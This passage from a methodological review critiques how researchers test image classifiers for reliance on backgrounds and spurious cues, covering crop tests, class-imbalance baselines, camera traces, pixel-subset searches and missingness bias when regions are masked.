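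These networks may also not be typical. They averaged 68.1% accuracy on whole pictures, while Olsen and colleagues reached 95.1% with Inception-v3 and 95.7% with ResNet-50. In the original study, accuracy levelled off only after about 100 passes through the training set, but Dalal and colleagues stopped after ten at most. A poorly trained network may predict the most common class more often than a well-trained one.

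### The same problem in WeedCrop and in cancer images

WeedCrop has the largest margin of all, and most of it has the same cause. The class sizes follow, approximately, from a baseline that Dalal and colleagues computed by assigning labels at random. It uses the F1 score, which combines a class's recall with its precision, the share of pictures given that label that really belong to the class. If the larger of two classes makes up a share q of the pictures, random labels have an expected macro F1 of about

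½ × [q/(q + ½) + (1 − q)/(3/2 − q)]

For WeedCrop this baseline was 38.7%, which implies that q is about 93%. Always naming the larger class would therefore score about as well as the networks did on whole pictures (92.2%), which is why their accuracy hardly fell on the patches.

Comparing macro F1 with the score for random labels can mislead in the same way. On WeedCrop patches, macro F1 ranged from roughly 45% to 62%. Dalal and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier could tell the classes apart, because random labels score 38.7%. But a classifier that always predicts the larger class would score about 48%. Macro recall is a safer measure here, since any constant answer scores exactly 1/K for K classes.

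On the balanced WeedCrop set, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 had accuracy near 50%, macro precision near 25% and macro F1 near 33%, which is what a network would score by giving every patch the same label. DenseNet121 and VGG16 did better, with macro precision of about 77–78% and macro F1 of about 45–54% at most locations. This pattern fits a network that rarely predicts the smaller class but is nearly always right when it does. But the evidence is thin. A fifth of WeedCrop's 2,822 pictures is 564, and only about 40 of those belong to the smaller class, so five to ten correct predictions would be enough to produce these scores. Dalal and colleagues drew only one balanced subset per dataset and acknowledge that they didn't measure how much the results vary between draws.

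Some striking results in medicine also seem to come from classifiers that give every picture the same label. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the same kinds of networks on 20 by 20 crops from thirteen cancer datasets. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin pictures, each of the four networks scored 93.42% on each of the four corners. Sixteen separately trained classifiers are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places unless each gives every picture the same label.

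Okonoda and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with equal class sizes and still reported high accuracy. But the test pictures for PathMNIST, a set of tissue pictures, can't have been balanced. On three of the four corners, Inception V3 had an accuracy and a precision of 81.36% and a recall of 100%. These figures can occur together only if the network gave every picture the same label and 81.36% of the test pictures had that label. (The column headings in the published table are misaligned, since they pair an F1 of 100% with a recall of 81%, which is impossible.) The other three networks scored at most 1.6 points more on any crop. The balanced run on DermaMNIST, with 458 pictures per class, often gave more than 90% on background patches. That would be strong evidence of a real signal if the test pictures were balanced, but the PathMNIST figures make this uncertain.

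### OpenSprayer and the weaker signals

OpenSprayer shows the opposite pattern. The same calculation from its random-label baseline (44.8%) puts the larger class at about 81% of the pictures. The networks averaged 70.2% accuracy on the patches, so they would have scored higher by always naming the larger class. The patches were still useful, since all four networks stayed above 50% on the balanced set and their macro precision, recall and F1 were well above baseline. Comparing accuracy only with the majority rate would miss this.

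A network's accuracy can be below the majority rate even when its macro recall is above chance. Suppose a network gets 70% of the larger class right and 71% of the smaller. Its accuracy is 0.81 × 70% + 0.19 × 71%, or about 70.2%, well below the majority rate of 81%. Its macro recall is 70.5%, far above the 50% of a constant answer. Mistakes on the larger class lower the network's accuracy, but its answers do depend on what is in the patch.

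The OpenSprayer networks can get information about the label from a patch, even though they were trained on whole pictures. They may not rely on that information when they see a whole picture, where other cues may dominate. A patch can be sufficient for some pictures without being necessary, and only a removal test can show whether it is necessary.

On Cassava, mean patch accuracy was 13.6 points above uniform chance, but macro recall was close to chance. ResNet50V2 kept the strongest signal after balancing, with a macro precision of about 36% at some locations, while DenseNet121 and VGG16 fell to chance or below on most measures. Accuracies ranged from 16.0% to 55.8%, which could happen if the networks default to different classes. A network that always predicts a common disease scores far above uniform chance, and one that always predicts a rare disease scores below it, even though neither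 uses any information from the patch.

Sugarcane and PlantVillage had smaller margins, of 7.8 and 6.2 points, and Dalal and colleagues didn't run the balanced test on them. Patches do beat uniform chance on six of the eight datasets, as they claim, but only OpenSprayer passes the stricter test with all four networks.

A fixed-crop test should therefore report how often the network gives each label, as well as the macro recall. These counts make it obvious when the network gives the same label for every crop. Running the network on a plain grey square, the equivalent of a fully masked picture, also helps to find its default answer.

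### What enlargement does to a patch

Enlarging a 20-pixel patch to fill a 224 by 224 input stretches it 11.2 times in each direction, or about 15 times for InceptionV3, which takes 299 by 299 pixels. Each original pixel then covers an area of about 125 pixels, or more than 220 for InceptionV3. Depending on the interpolation method, the result is a smooth blur or blocks of flat colour. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer fits inside the area of one original pixel, so it responds to an almost uniform colour instead of the edges and textures it responded to in training.

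This distribution shift can distort the result in either direction. A network that relies heavily on soil texture at its normal scale may fail to recognise it after enlargement, so the test underestimates its reliance on the background. The unfamiliar input may also push the network towards one class, which inflates accuracy if that class is common, as happened with DeepWeeds. Low accuracy on patches is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the background. On Oxford 102, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 1.7%, which could mean that the network uses only the flowers or that it can't classify blurred squares.

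Enlargement also changes the apparent size of everything in the patch. A blade of grass two pixels wide becomes 22 pixels wide and may look more like a leaf, and a leaf ten pixels wide fills half the frame. The cue is still there, but the network may never have seen it at that scale. Fatima and colleagues shrank objects and found that size matters a great deal to such networks. Dalal and colleagues varied the rotation, brightness and left-right orientation of their training pictures, but not the scale. Olsen and colleagues did vary the scale, but only between half and full size, which is far less than an elevenfold change.

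Shrinking the whole picture to 20 by 20 pixels and enlarging it again can help separate the loss of content from the effects of enlargement. The network then gets an equally blurred picture that still shows the whole scene. If it fails on this picture too, its failure on the corner patch is weak evidence about what the corner contains. This control doesn't reproduce the change in apparent size, because objects return to their original size. A larger crop reduces both the blur and the change in size, since a crop half the width of the picture needs only a twofold enlargement, but it is also more likely to include part of the object.

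Another option is to leave the patch at its original size and position and fill the rest of the frame with grey. This preserves scale and position but adds a large blank area and a sharp border, which were absent from the training images. If the network can identify the class from the patch in both versions of the test, the result is less likely to be a side effect of one alteration.

### When the patch shows the object

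The centre crop gives the weakest evidence of the five, because photographers and technicians usually put the subject in the middle. Okonoda and colleagues report that VGG16 scored 84.84% on whole pictures from NoduleMNIST, a set of lung scans, and 85.81% on the centre crops. They take this as a sign that the network can identify cancer without medical information. But the nodule is in the centre of these scans, and the researchers note that the crop may contain part of it, so a network that relies on the nodule would also do well on the crop.

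Corners aren't always background. In a microscope picture of tissue, such as those in PathMNIST, every corner can contain tissue whose colour and texture are related to the disease. A 20-pixel square may be too small for a pathologist to make a diagnosis but still contain relevant information. In a field photograph, a large weed can reach the edge of the frame. Dalal and colleagues call their patches "background-dominated" for this reason, and they list as a limitation that a large object can appear even in a corner. They kept the results for the five locations separate, but the margin averages all of them, including the centre.

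If a dataset has outlines or bounding boxes around the objects, a researcher can leave out every patch that overlaps the object and report the centre separately. Without outlines, they can look through a random sample of patches and count how many show part of the object. This matters most for OpenSprayer, where the signal is real but could come from weeds in the patches, the surrounding field, or how the pictures were taken.

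### Traces of the lens and the camera

Even a patch of blank wall contains traces of the equipment that recorded it. Most lenses pass slightly more light to the centre of the sensor than to its edges, so a photograph gets darker towards the border, an effect called vignetting. Lenses also bend different colours by different amounts, so the green part of the picture can be slightly larger or smaller than the red and blue parts. This effect, called chromatic aberration, leaves thin green or purple fringes along edges, and the direction of the fringes depends on where the patch was relative to the centre of the lens.

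Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2021), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, trained a ResNet-18 to use such traces. They divided photographs into a 4 by 4 grid, took patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and had the network predict which of the 16 cells each patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. It did best on patches with many sharp edges and worst on blurry ones. Shrinking the green channel of the test photographs, which exaggerates the fringes, raised accuracy considerably, and stronger vignetting also helped. The network therefore used the lens traces, although the content of a patch can also give hints, since the sky is usually at the top.

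In a fixed-crop test, all the patches come from the same place in the image, so their position doesn't help to tell the classes apart. Lens traces become a problem when they differ between classes, which can happen if the photographers used different lenses for different classes or if someone had already cropped the pictures of one class. The top left corner of a cropped picture comes from nearer the middle of the original photograph, and its fringes and brightness can reveal that the picture was cropped.

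Camera traces can link a blank patch to a class more directly. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They hid the central 95% of each photograph, leaving a rim about three pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, so that the encoders could not recognise objects. Then they trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to name the camera's manufacturer, with different photographers in the training and test sets. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and more than 30% with some of them.

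An encoder may contain camera information without using it to recognise objects. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated when encoders do use it. They first found links between camera settings and subject matter in ordinary training data. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, for example, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They then created an artificial link in ImageNet by assigning one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class. Each training picture got its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, and they trained a separate ResNet50 for each value of p.

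At high values of p, accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell, while accuracy on test pictures with the same link between class and compression rose. These networks had learned to use compression traces that people can hardly see. The traces are spread over the whole picture, so a crop from any corner contains them.

A classifier's success on a blank patch can show that it uses a shortcut without showing what the shortcut is. Dalal and colleagues say that their test can't show whether a network uses soil colour, lighting or some accident of how the dataset was collected. Enlarging the patch also stretches the fine pixel patterns that a camera leaves, which may hide them from a network that uses them at normal scale.

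If a researcher suspects that the file format is affecting the result, they can recompress every picture with the same settings and repeat the test, although traces of the earlier compression may survive. Blurring is another option, but it doesn't remove everything. When Stojnić and colleagues added blurring to a ResNet50's training, the network became less sensitive to compression and other processing, but hardly less sensitive to the camera and its settings. Also adding random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both kinds of sensitivity by a large factor.

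## Searching for the best crop or the smallest sufficient set of pixels

A crop at a fixed place can miss the region that a classifier relies on, so some researchers let an algorithm choose the region for each picture. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) searched over crops in *ImageNet-Hard*, and Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) searched over individual pixels in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. The scores are dated because most of the networks they tested are several generations old, but the difficulties in interpreting such scores apply to any network. The main difficulty is that a search makes many attempts per picture, and some succeed by luck.

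### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues resized each picture so that its shorter side was S pixels long. They divided it into a 3 by 3 grid and cut a 224 by 224 pixel crop around each cell's centre, or "anchor point". Where a crop extended past the picture, they filled the gap with zeros. Using 36 values of S, from 10 to 1,024, and nine anchor points, they made 324 versions of each picture. They ran a trained classifier on all of them and counted the picture as correctly classified if at least one version got the right label.

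The table shows the results for ResNet-50, in per cent. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers had got wrong, and ObjectNet contains everyday objects in varied poses and surroundings. The 36 crops are those that together covered the most pictures. The last two columns give baselines for guessing 324 times.

| Test set | Classes | One crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 | Guessing, upper bound | Guessing, independent tries |
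|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 75.75 | 94.46 | 96.78 | 32.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 0.21 | 55.68 | 66.68 | 100 | 80.3 |
| ObjectNet | 113 | 36.18 | 69.60 | 76.83 | 100 | 94.4 |

The accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, rose from 56.16% to 90.03% on ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that later networks may have improved largely by learning where to zoom, and less by computing better features. Whether they are right depends on how much of AlexNet's gain comes from the search itself.

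### What 324 tries are worth

With K classes, the probability that at least one of N random guesses is right is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, N/K. Taesiri and colleagues use this bound as their baseline. For 324 guesses, it is 32.4% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With 200 classes the sum is 1.62, so they cap the baseline at 100%.

The bound is exact for someone who never repeats a guess. Naming 324 different classes out of 1,000 includes the right one 32.4% of the time, and 324 tries are more than enough to name all 200. Someone who draws every guess independently will repeat some labels, and succeeds with probability

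1 − (1 − 1/K)^N

This is 27.7% for 1,000 classes and 80.3% for 200. (The paper's text gives ObjectNet 313 classes, but its baseline of 31.85% for 36 guesses fits 113.)

Neither baseline describes a real network, because many of the crops overlap and a network often gives them the same label. The 324 crops can therefore amount to far fewer separate guesses, so ResNet-50 can score below both baselines on ImageNet-A while still getting useful information from the pictures.

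On ImageNet, random guessing is too weak a comparison, because a network's wrong predictions are usually plausible. If a network confuses two breeds of dog, it will probably predict each breed for at least one of 324 crops, and the search then counts the picture as correct. Carter and colleagues report that the right label is among a standard ResNet50's five highest-scoring labels for 92.86% of whole ImageNet pictures, while choosing the best of 36 crops gives 94.46%. Much of the improvement from searching crops could therefore come from allowing several plausible predictions per picture, even if no crop reveals anything new.

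The search succeeds easily, even on many pictures whose ImageNet labels have been judged incorrect. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, or roughly 6,000. With the best of 324 crops, ResNet-50 fails to match the original label on only 3.22% of the pictures, or 1,610. Even if all of those pictures had incorrect labels, the search would still have matched about 4,400 labels that the new annotators rejected. Some of these labels may be defensible, since the annotators left out tiny objects that a zoom can reveal, and others are near misses, such as one snake species for another.

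Volkov and colleagues also ran a more limited version of the test, in which they cut a tight crop around each labelled object, about two per picture, and counted a picture as correct if any of its crops got the right label. The gain over using whole pictures ranged from 0.2 points for a large EfficientNet to 6.3 points for the multimodal language model Gemma 4. Stronger models have less room to improve, but having about two tries instead of 324 must also explain some of the difference between the two versions' results.

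The gains are also small without the true label. Taesiri and colleagues adapted MEMO, a method that adjusts a network at test time until it gives confident, consistent answers on 16 altered copies of a picture. With random zoomed-in crops as the copies, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 77.50%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 21 when the researcher uses the label to pick the best crop.

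A useful control would be to repeat the search for a wrong label, preferably the most plausible one. If the search finds a crop labeled "junco" nearly as often in images of sparrows as in images of juncos, finding such a crop is weak evidence of what the crop contains.

### Centre bias

Taesiri and colleagues also scored each anchor separately, which shows where in the frame the successful crops are. They used a reduced set of crops for this, about 25 per anchor on average. On ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-50 reached 96.77% at the centre and 94.53–95.92% at the other eight anchors. On ImageNet-A it reached 46.49% at the centre but only 21.17–27.61% elsewhere. On ObjectNet it reached 69.30% at the centre, about 62% at the anchors to the left and right of it, and 47–50% in the top and bottom rows.

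Taesiri and colleagues attribute the bias in ObjectNet to the long format of its smartphone pictures, which have aspect ratios of 2:3 or 9:16. In an upright picture of this shape, the top and bottom anchors are much farther from the middle than the side anchors are.

The gap on ImageNet is small even though Fatima and colleagues found that most of its objects are near the centre. They also found that an object's bounding box covers about half of the picture on average, so an off-centre crop will usually contain a good part of the object.

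The comparison between anchors is uneven, however, because some crops contain more filler than others. For a square picture resized to 256 pixels, the top left crop extends 70 pixels past the edge in both directions, so more than half of it is filler, while the centre crop has none. This handicap disappears only at 672 pixels, where the nine crops tile the picture exactly. At the eight smallest scales, every crop contains the whole picture, so the anchors differ only in where it sits on the blank canvas. The reduced set of crops may also have left some anchors with more tries than others. Moving off-centre does little harm on ImageNet, which suggests that filler matters little for easy pictures, but it may matter more for hard ones. Repeating the comparison with scales of 672 and above, and the same number of crops at each anchor, would settle whether these differences affect the results.

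Taesiri and colleagues also tested a fixed crop, without searching for the best one for each picture. When they enlarged every ImageNet-A picture and kept only the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from almost zero to 14.58%. Some of this gain is a selection effect, because if a dataset consists of pictures that a network gets wrong in their usual framing, the network will do better with almost any other framing. But the same crop also raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, from 9.64% to 24.69%. Higher scores on these datasets can therefore come from ignoring the edges of the picture, which isn't the ability the datasets were meant to measure.

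Label errors add to the problem. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 pictures in ImageNet-A have wrong labels. A method that finds crops the classifier matches to those wrong labels gets a higher score without recognising objects any better.

A model can also have a centre bias. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match web pictures with captions, did worse when Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in on the centre. They suggest that it needs some background. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports that as an object moves away from the centre, its concept becomes weaker in the vector that CLIP computes for the picture. Cropping around an off-centre object both centres it and removes clutter, so a successful crop doesn't show whether the object's position or the clutter caused the original mistake.

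### Removing pixels one at a time

Crops are rectangles, but a sufficient region can have any shape. Carter and colleagues looked for what they call a sufficient input subset. This is a minimal sufficient region, with the average value over all pictures as the fill, but it has to keep the network's confidence high and not just its label. If x_S is the picture with only the pixels in S left, and f_c is the network's confidence in class c, the condition is

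f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

The threshold τ was 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for ImageNet, and c was the class that the network predicted for the whole picture.

The original search starts with the whole picture. It masks each remaining pixel in turn, measures the confidence, and permanently removes the pixel whose removal leaves the confidence highest. It repeats this until no pixels are left and records the order of removal. Then, from the fully masked picture, it restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

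For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 1,024 pixels, this takes about half a million runs of the network. For an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels, it would take about four billion, so Carter and colleagues used a shortcut. They computed the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates the effect of masking each pixel from a single backward pass through the network. They then removed the 100 pixels whose masking should reduce the confidence least, recomputed the gradient, and continued. This takes about 900 gradient computations per picture. They processed 32 pictures together in one to two minutes.

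The faster version, batched gradient SIS, also restores pixels in blocks of 100 until the confidence reaches the threshold. The final set is always sufficient, because the algorithm checks it on the network. It may not be minimal, because the gradient is only an estimate and the last block can contain unneeded pixels.

On CIFAR-10, the average subset for three networks was 2.2–2.5% of the picture, or 22 to 26 pixels. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, it was about 9%. Most of the subsets look like scattered dots. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

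### Retraining on 5% of the pixels

In the next experiment, they kept only the pixels that the search had removed last, 5% of each picture on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, and set the rest to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three columns of results are for networks trained on whole pictures, and the last two are for new networks trained and tested on the reduced pictures.

| Network | Whole pictures | Chosen pixels | Random pixels | Retrained, chosen pixels | Retrained, random pixels |
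|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

The search keeps the pixels that preserve the network's own prediction, so if it succeeds on every picture, accuracy on the chosen pixels must equal accuracy on whole pictures. This makes the close match between the two on CIFAR-10 less surprising.

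Retraining is meant to be an independent check. Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels carry real statistical patterns, because new networks can learn from them and do well on new pictures. But the choice of pixels can also reveal the class. Suppose a search kept only the first pixel of every plane picture, only the second pixel of every car picture, and so on for the other classes. A new network could read the class from the pixel's position, whatever its colour. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the labels contain no noise and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector can encode the label in this way by keeping a single feature. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves a related result for selections based on the predicted class. Such selections can leave out features that count against that class, which makes it look more likely than it is.

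Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information. Let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the masked picture. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and a vertical bar means "once this is known". Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

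The left side determines how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is the information in the kept pixels, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the picture, as when the missing pixels all have one reserved value. Rong and colleagues found significant leakage from the mask's shape with popular methods on real pictures.

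The supplement to the pixel study contains a strong hint of such leakage. Carter and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on the pixels that a ResNet18 had chosen, and it reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.5% when trained on whole pictures. A ResNet18 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet20 reached 92.5%, compared with 95.2% when trained on whole pictures. In both cases the accuracy is close to that of the network that chose the pixels. The simplest explanation is that the chosen pixels encode that network's prediction, right or wrong, and the new network learns to decode it.

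Random pixels can't leak anything this way, yet they still allow 50–54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where uniform chance is 10%. On ImageNet, a retrained Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random 10% of the pixels, seven points below its accuracy with the chosen ones. Scattered pixels preserve something like a rough thumbnail of the scene, so these scores show that the images are redundant but don't show that the remaining information is meaningless. The original Inception v3 scored less than 1% on the same random pixels, so an image can contain a lot of information that a particular network doesn't use.

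A researcher could directly measure how much the masks reveal about the class by training a classifier on the masks alone, with 1 for every kept pixel and 0 for every removed one. If this classifier is much more accurate than always guessing the most common class, the retrained classifier's scores are weaker evidence about the pixels' content.

### The human comparison

Four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks had labelled correctly and confidently. They got 19.2% right when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when they saw 30%, and 68.2% when they saw half. People get about 94% right on whole pictures.

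This supports the claim that the subsets contain little that a person can recognise. It doesn't show that networks are better than people at reading fragments, because the search picked pixels that suited the networks, and networks trained on whole pictures did no better than chance on random pixels. The participants also got no labelled examples, while the retrained networks learned from a training set of masked pictures.

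### Where the chosen pixels are

Carter and colleagues mapped how often each pixel position belonged to a sufficient subset. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the subsets for Inception v3 were concentrated along the image borders. For a pizza, the pixels were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. The researchers concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

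Carter and colleagues' other maps should be read with caution. The way their search handled ties caused a cluster along the bottom border of ResNet20's map on CIFAR-10, which could be mistaken for a spatial shortcut. When several pixels did equally little damage, the program always broke the tie in the same way, and this seems to have favoured the bottom rows. After they added a tiny amount of random noise to break ties, the cluster moved to the centre of the pictures.

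The choice of algorithm also affects which pixels are found. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, most of the pixels it selected were near the edges, unlike those from the original search. As they point out, every subset from either method is sufficient. But if one network has sufficient subsets both at the edge and in the middle, a map of them partly reflects which subsets the search tends to find. The ImageNet map comes from the gradient version, so it is weak evidence that Inception v3 depends on borders. Blanking out the borders of whole pictures would be a more direct test.

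### One network's pixels don't work for another

One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, got only 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 got 29.2% and a VGG16 got 27.5%.

Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns and that each network learns its own. The search may instead exploit quirks of one network. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so this search has far more chances to find a subset that works by luck than a search over 324 crops. The scores of 26–29% are well above chance, so the subsets contain some evidence that other networks can use. But most of what makes a subset sufficient seems specific to the network the algorithm searched. Researchers who want to learn about the dataset and not just one network can start by checking the subsets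 on a second network, which takes little computation.

The size of a subset also depends on how a network's confidence is scaled. Carter and colleagues rescaled their networks' confidence to match their accuracy, without changing any predicted labels. VGG16's average subset then grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the picture, though only 23 pictures still reached the 0.99 threshold. Carter and colleagues therefore avoid comparing subset sizes between networks.

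### Minimal regions in newer networks

Requiring only that the label stay the same avoids this problem. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 networks this way on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Its program, ReX, splits a picture into four parts, masks them in different combinations, and divides the parts that matter into smaller ones. After 20 rounds from different starting splits, it ranks the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the label. It then adds them to a blank picture in that order until the network gives the original label again. Finding the smallest set exactly is computationally intractable, so the sets are only approximately minimal.

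The sufficient set covered an average of 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt, the lowest of any model tested, and 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting. They also note that a small set may reflect how well a network copes with the distribution shift that masking causes.

Different networks' sets overlapped little. On a scale where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets, the sets from the best models of the five designs scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against each other. Small sets overlap little by chance, though. The sets for EVA Giant (5.4% of the picture) and Inception V4 (23%) scored 0.14, compared with about 0.09 for sets of the same sizes with pixels placed at random.

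Kelly and colleagues found that sufficient sets of pixels were slightly larger for misclassified pictures, by 2.6% of the picture's area, whereas Carter and colleagues had found them to be smaller. The two studies used different networks and different criteria, one requiring high confidence and the other only the label. Until someone compares the criteria on the same networks, the size of a set is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

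Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, replaced the step-by-step search with a mask that can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. They adjusted all the values together to preserve the network's output while keeping the mask small. They filled the hidden parts with a mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same picture, and they state that a mask is sufficient only together with this fill. With a different fill, which estimated hidden pixels from their neighbours, a vision transformer still gave the original class an average probability of 74.2% when the top 10% of pixels were kept.

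When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search on the same network from different random starts, the masks shared about 60% of their combined area. Masks for a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt shared only about 13%. The researchers take this as evidence that the two designs rely on different parts of a picture. But they didn't retrain the network between searches. Since the pixel subsets found for one ResNet18 mostly failed on another, masks for two separately trained networks of the same design might overlap nearly as little.

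Other recent methods search over larger units than pixels. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) combines small regions of similar colour until the network gives at least 90% of its original score with the rest blurred, and often finds several such sets in one picture. *DD-CAM* (2026) uses a technique from software debugging to search over a network's internal feature maps or patch tokens. It guarantees that removing any single unit from the final set changes the prediction, but a much smaller set may still exist because the guarantee covers only removals from the set the search reached.

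## Blanking out a region and keeping the rest

Crop and pixel searches find regions that are enough for a network to give its answer. A removal test checks whether a region is also necessary by blanking it out or replacing it and keeping the rest of the image. This is difficult because the network also responds to whatever fills the hole.

### From one picture to a test set

The researcher chooses a region, ideally before seeing any results, replaces its pixels in every test picture, and runs the trained network on both versions. Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one, and z_c the network's raw score for class c, before softmax. The effect on one picture is

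Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x′)

A positive Δ means the score was higher with the region in place. Over a test set, the researcher averages Δ and reports the drop in accuracy and the share of predicted labels that changed.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "maze", with negligible scores for everything else, so the probability of "dog" is 98%. Blacking out some grass leaves "dog" at 5 but raises "maze" to 6. The probability of "dog" falls to 27% and the label changes to "maze", although Δ for "dog" is zero. The grass did not support the "dog" label, and the label changed only because the black patch raised the score for "maze".

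### What fills the hole

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so the researcher has to put something in the hole. Transformers can do without.

| Replacement | What it adds or leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Black | Sharp edges and a dark shape |
| Mean colour of the dataset | The same edges, usually with less contrast |
| Colours drawn at random from the picture | A grainy texture with roughly the right colours |
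| Blur | The original colours and rough shapes |
| Values estimated from neighbouring pixels | A smooth continuation of the surroundings |
| Inpainting with a generative model | Plausible new content, possibly the removed object itself |
| Another picture's background | A new scene with its own cues, and a seam |
| Dropped tokens | No new pixels, but a gap in the sequence of positions |

*IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, describes most of the simple fills and notes that black often produces unrealistic pictures. Mean colour is neutral in one sense, because developers usually subtract the mean from every picture before the network processes it, which turns a mean-coloured patch into a block of zeros. But most convolutional networks also pad the edges of the frame with zeros, so even this patch can carry a signal.

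Inpainting looks the most natural, but a realistic fill can restore the information the researcher meant to remove. If a researcher masks a dog's snout, the generative model may paint another snout, since that is the most likely thing to find there. A model may also fill the gap in a picture of a flower with an insect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends inpainting and blurring as good candidates for erasing information. Both avoid hard edges, but neither guarantees that the information is gone.

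### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how filling in removed regions affects a network. They removed increasing numbers of 16-by-16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, blacking out the squares for a ResNet-50 and dropping the matching tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

When the researchers blacked out a random half of each picture, the ResNet's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword. The ResNet's labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was gone, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

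Other colours didn't help much, whether the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per picture, or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify completely blurred pictures. Very large squares also reduced the bias, which suggests that a removal test is safer with one solid block than with many small holes.

The bias can make methods that remove parts of an image unreliable. LIME, a popular way of explaining a classifier's answer, switches parts of the picture on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the lists of most important squares from different colours agreed little more than random lists would. Blacking out the squares that LIME ranked highest also changed the ResNet's labels no faster than blacking out random squares.

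In a further experiment, the team removed the people from 21,634 photographs and tested whether networks still found the other objects. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet's list of other objects more than dropping tokens changed the transformer's. Someone who tested only the ResNet might have wrongly concluded that it uses people as a shortcut to recognise the objects around them.

### Dropping tokens

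To drop tokens, the researcher deletes those for the unwanted region after the transformer has added the position embeddings, then passes the rest to the self-attention layers, which accept any number of tokens. With this method, ViT-S's predictions remained spread across all the classes, and its label often stayed the same even when large parts of the image were removed. When the label did change, the new one was usually related to the original.

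Part of this advantage belongs to the transformer and not to the method. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S as well, it was already much less biased than the ResNet, and dropping tokens improved it further. They also trained a second ViT-S with half of the tokens missing, and it behaved much like the original, so a shortened sequence doesn't seem to be very unfamiliar to this design. (Training with blacked-out squares fixed much of the ResNet's bias too, but the result is a different network from the one under test.)

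Token dropping removes whole patches, so if a region doesn't line up with them, the researcher has to drop every token whose patch overlaps it. A 20-by-20-pixel corner overlaps four 16-by-16 patches, so the network loses 1,024 pixels instead of 400.

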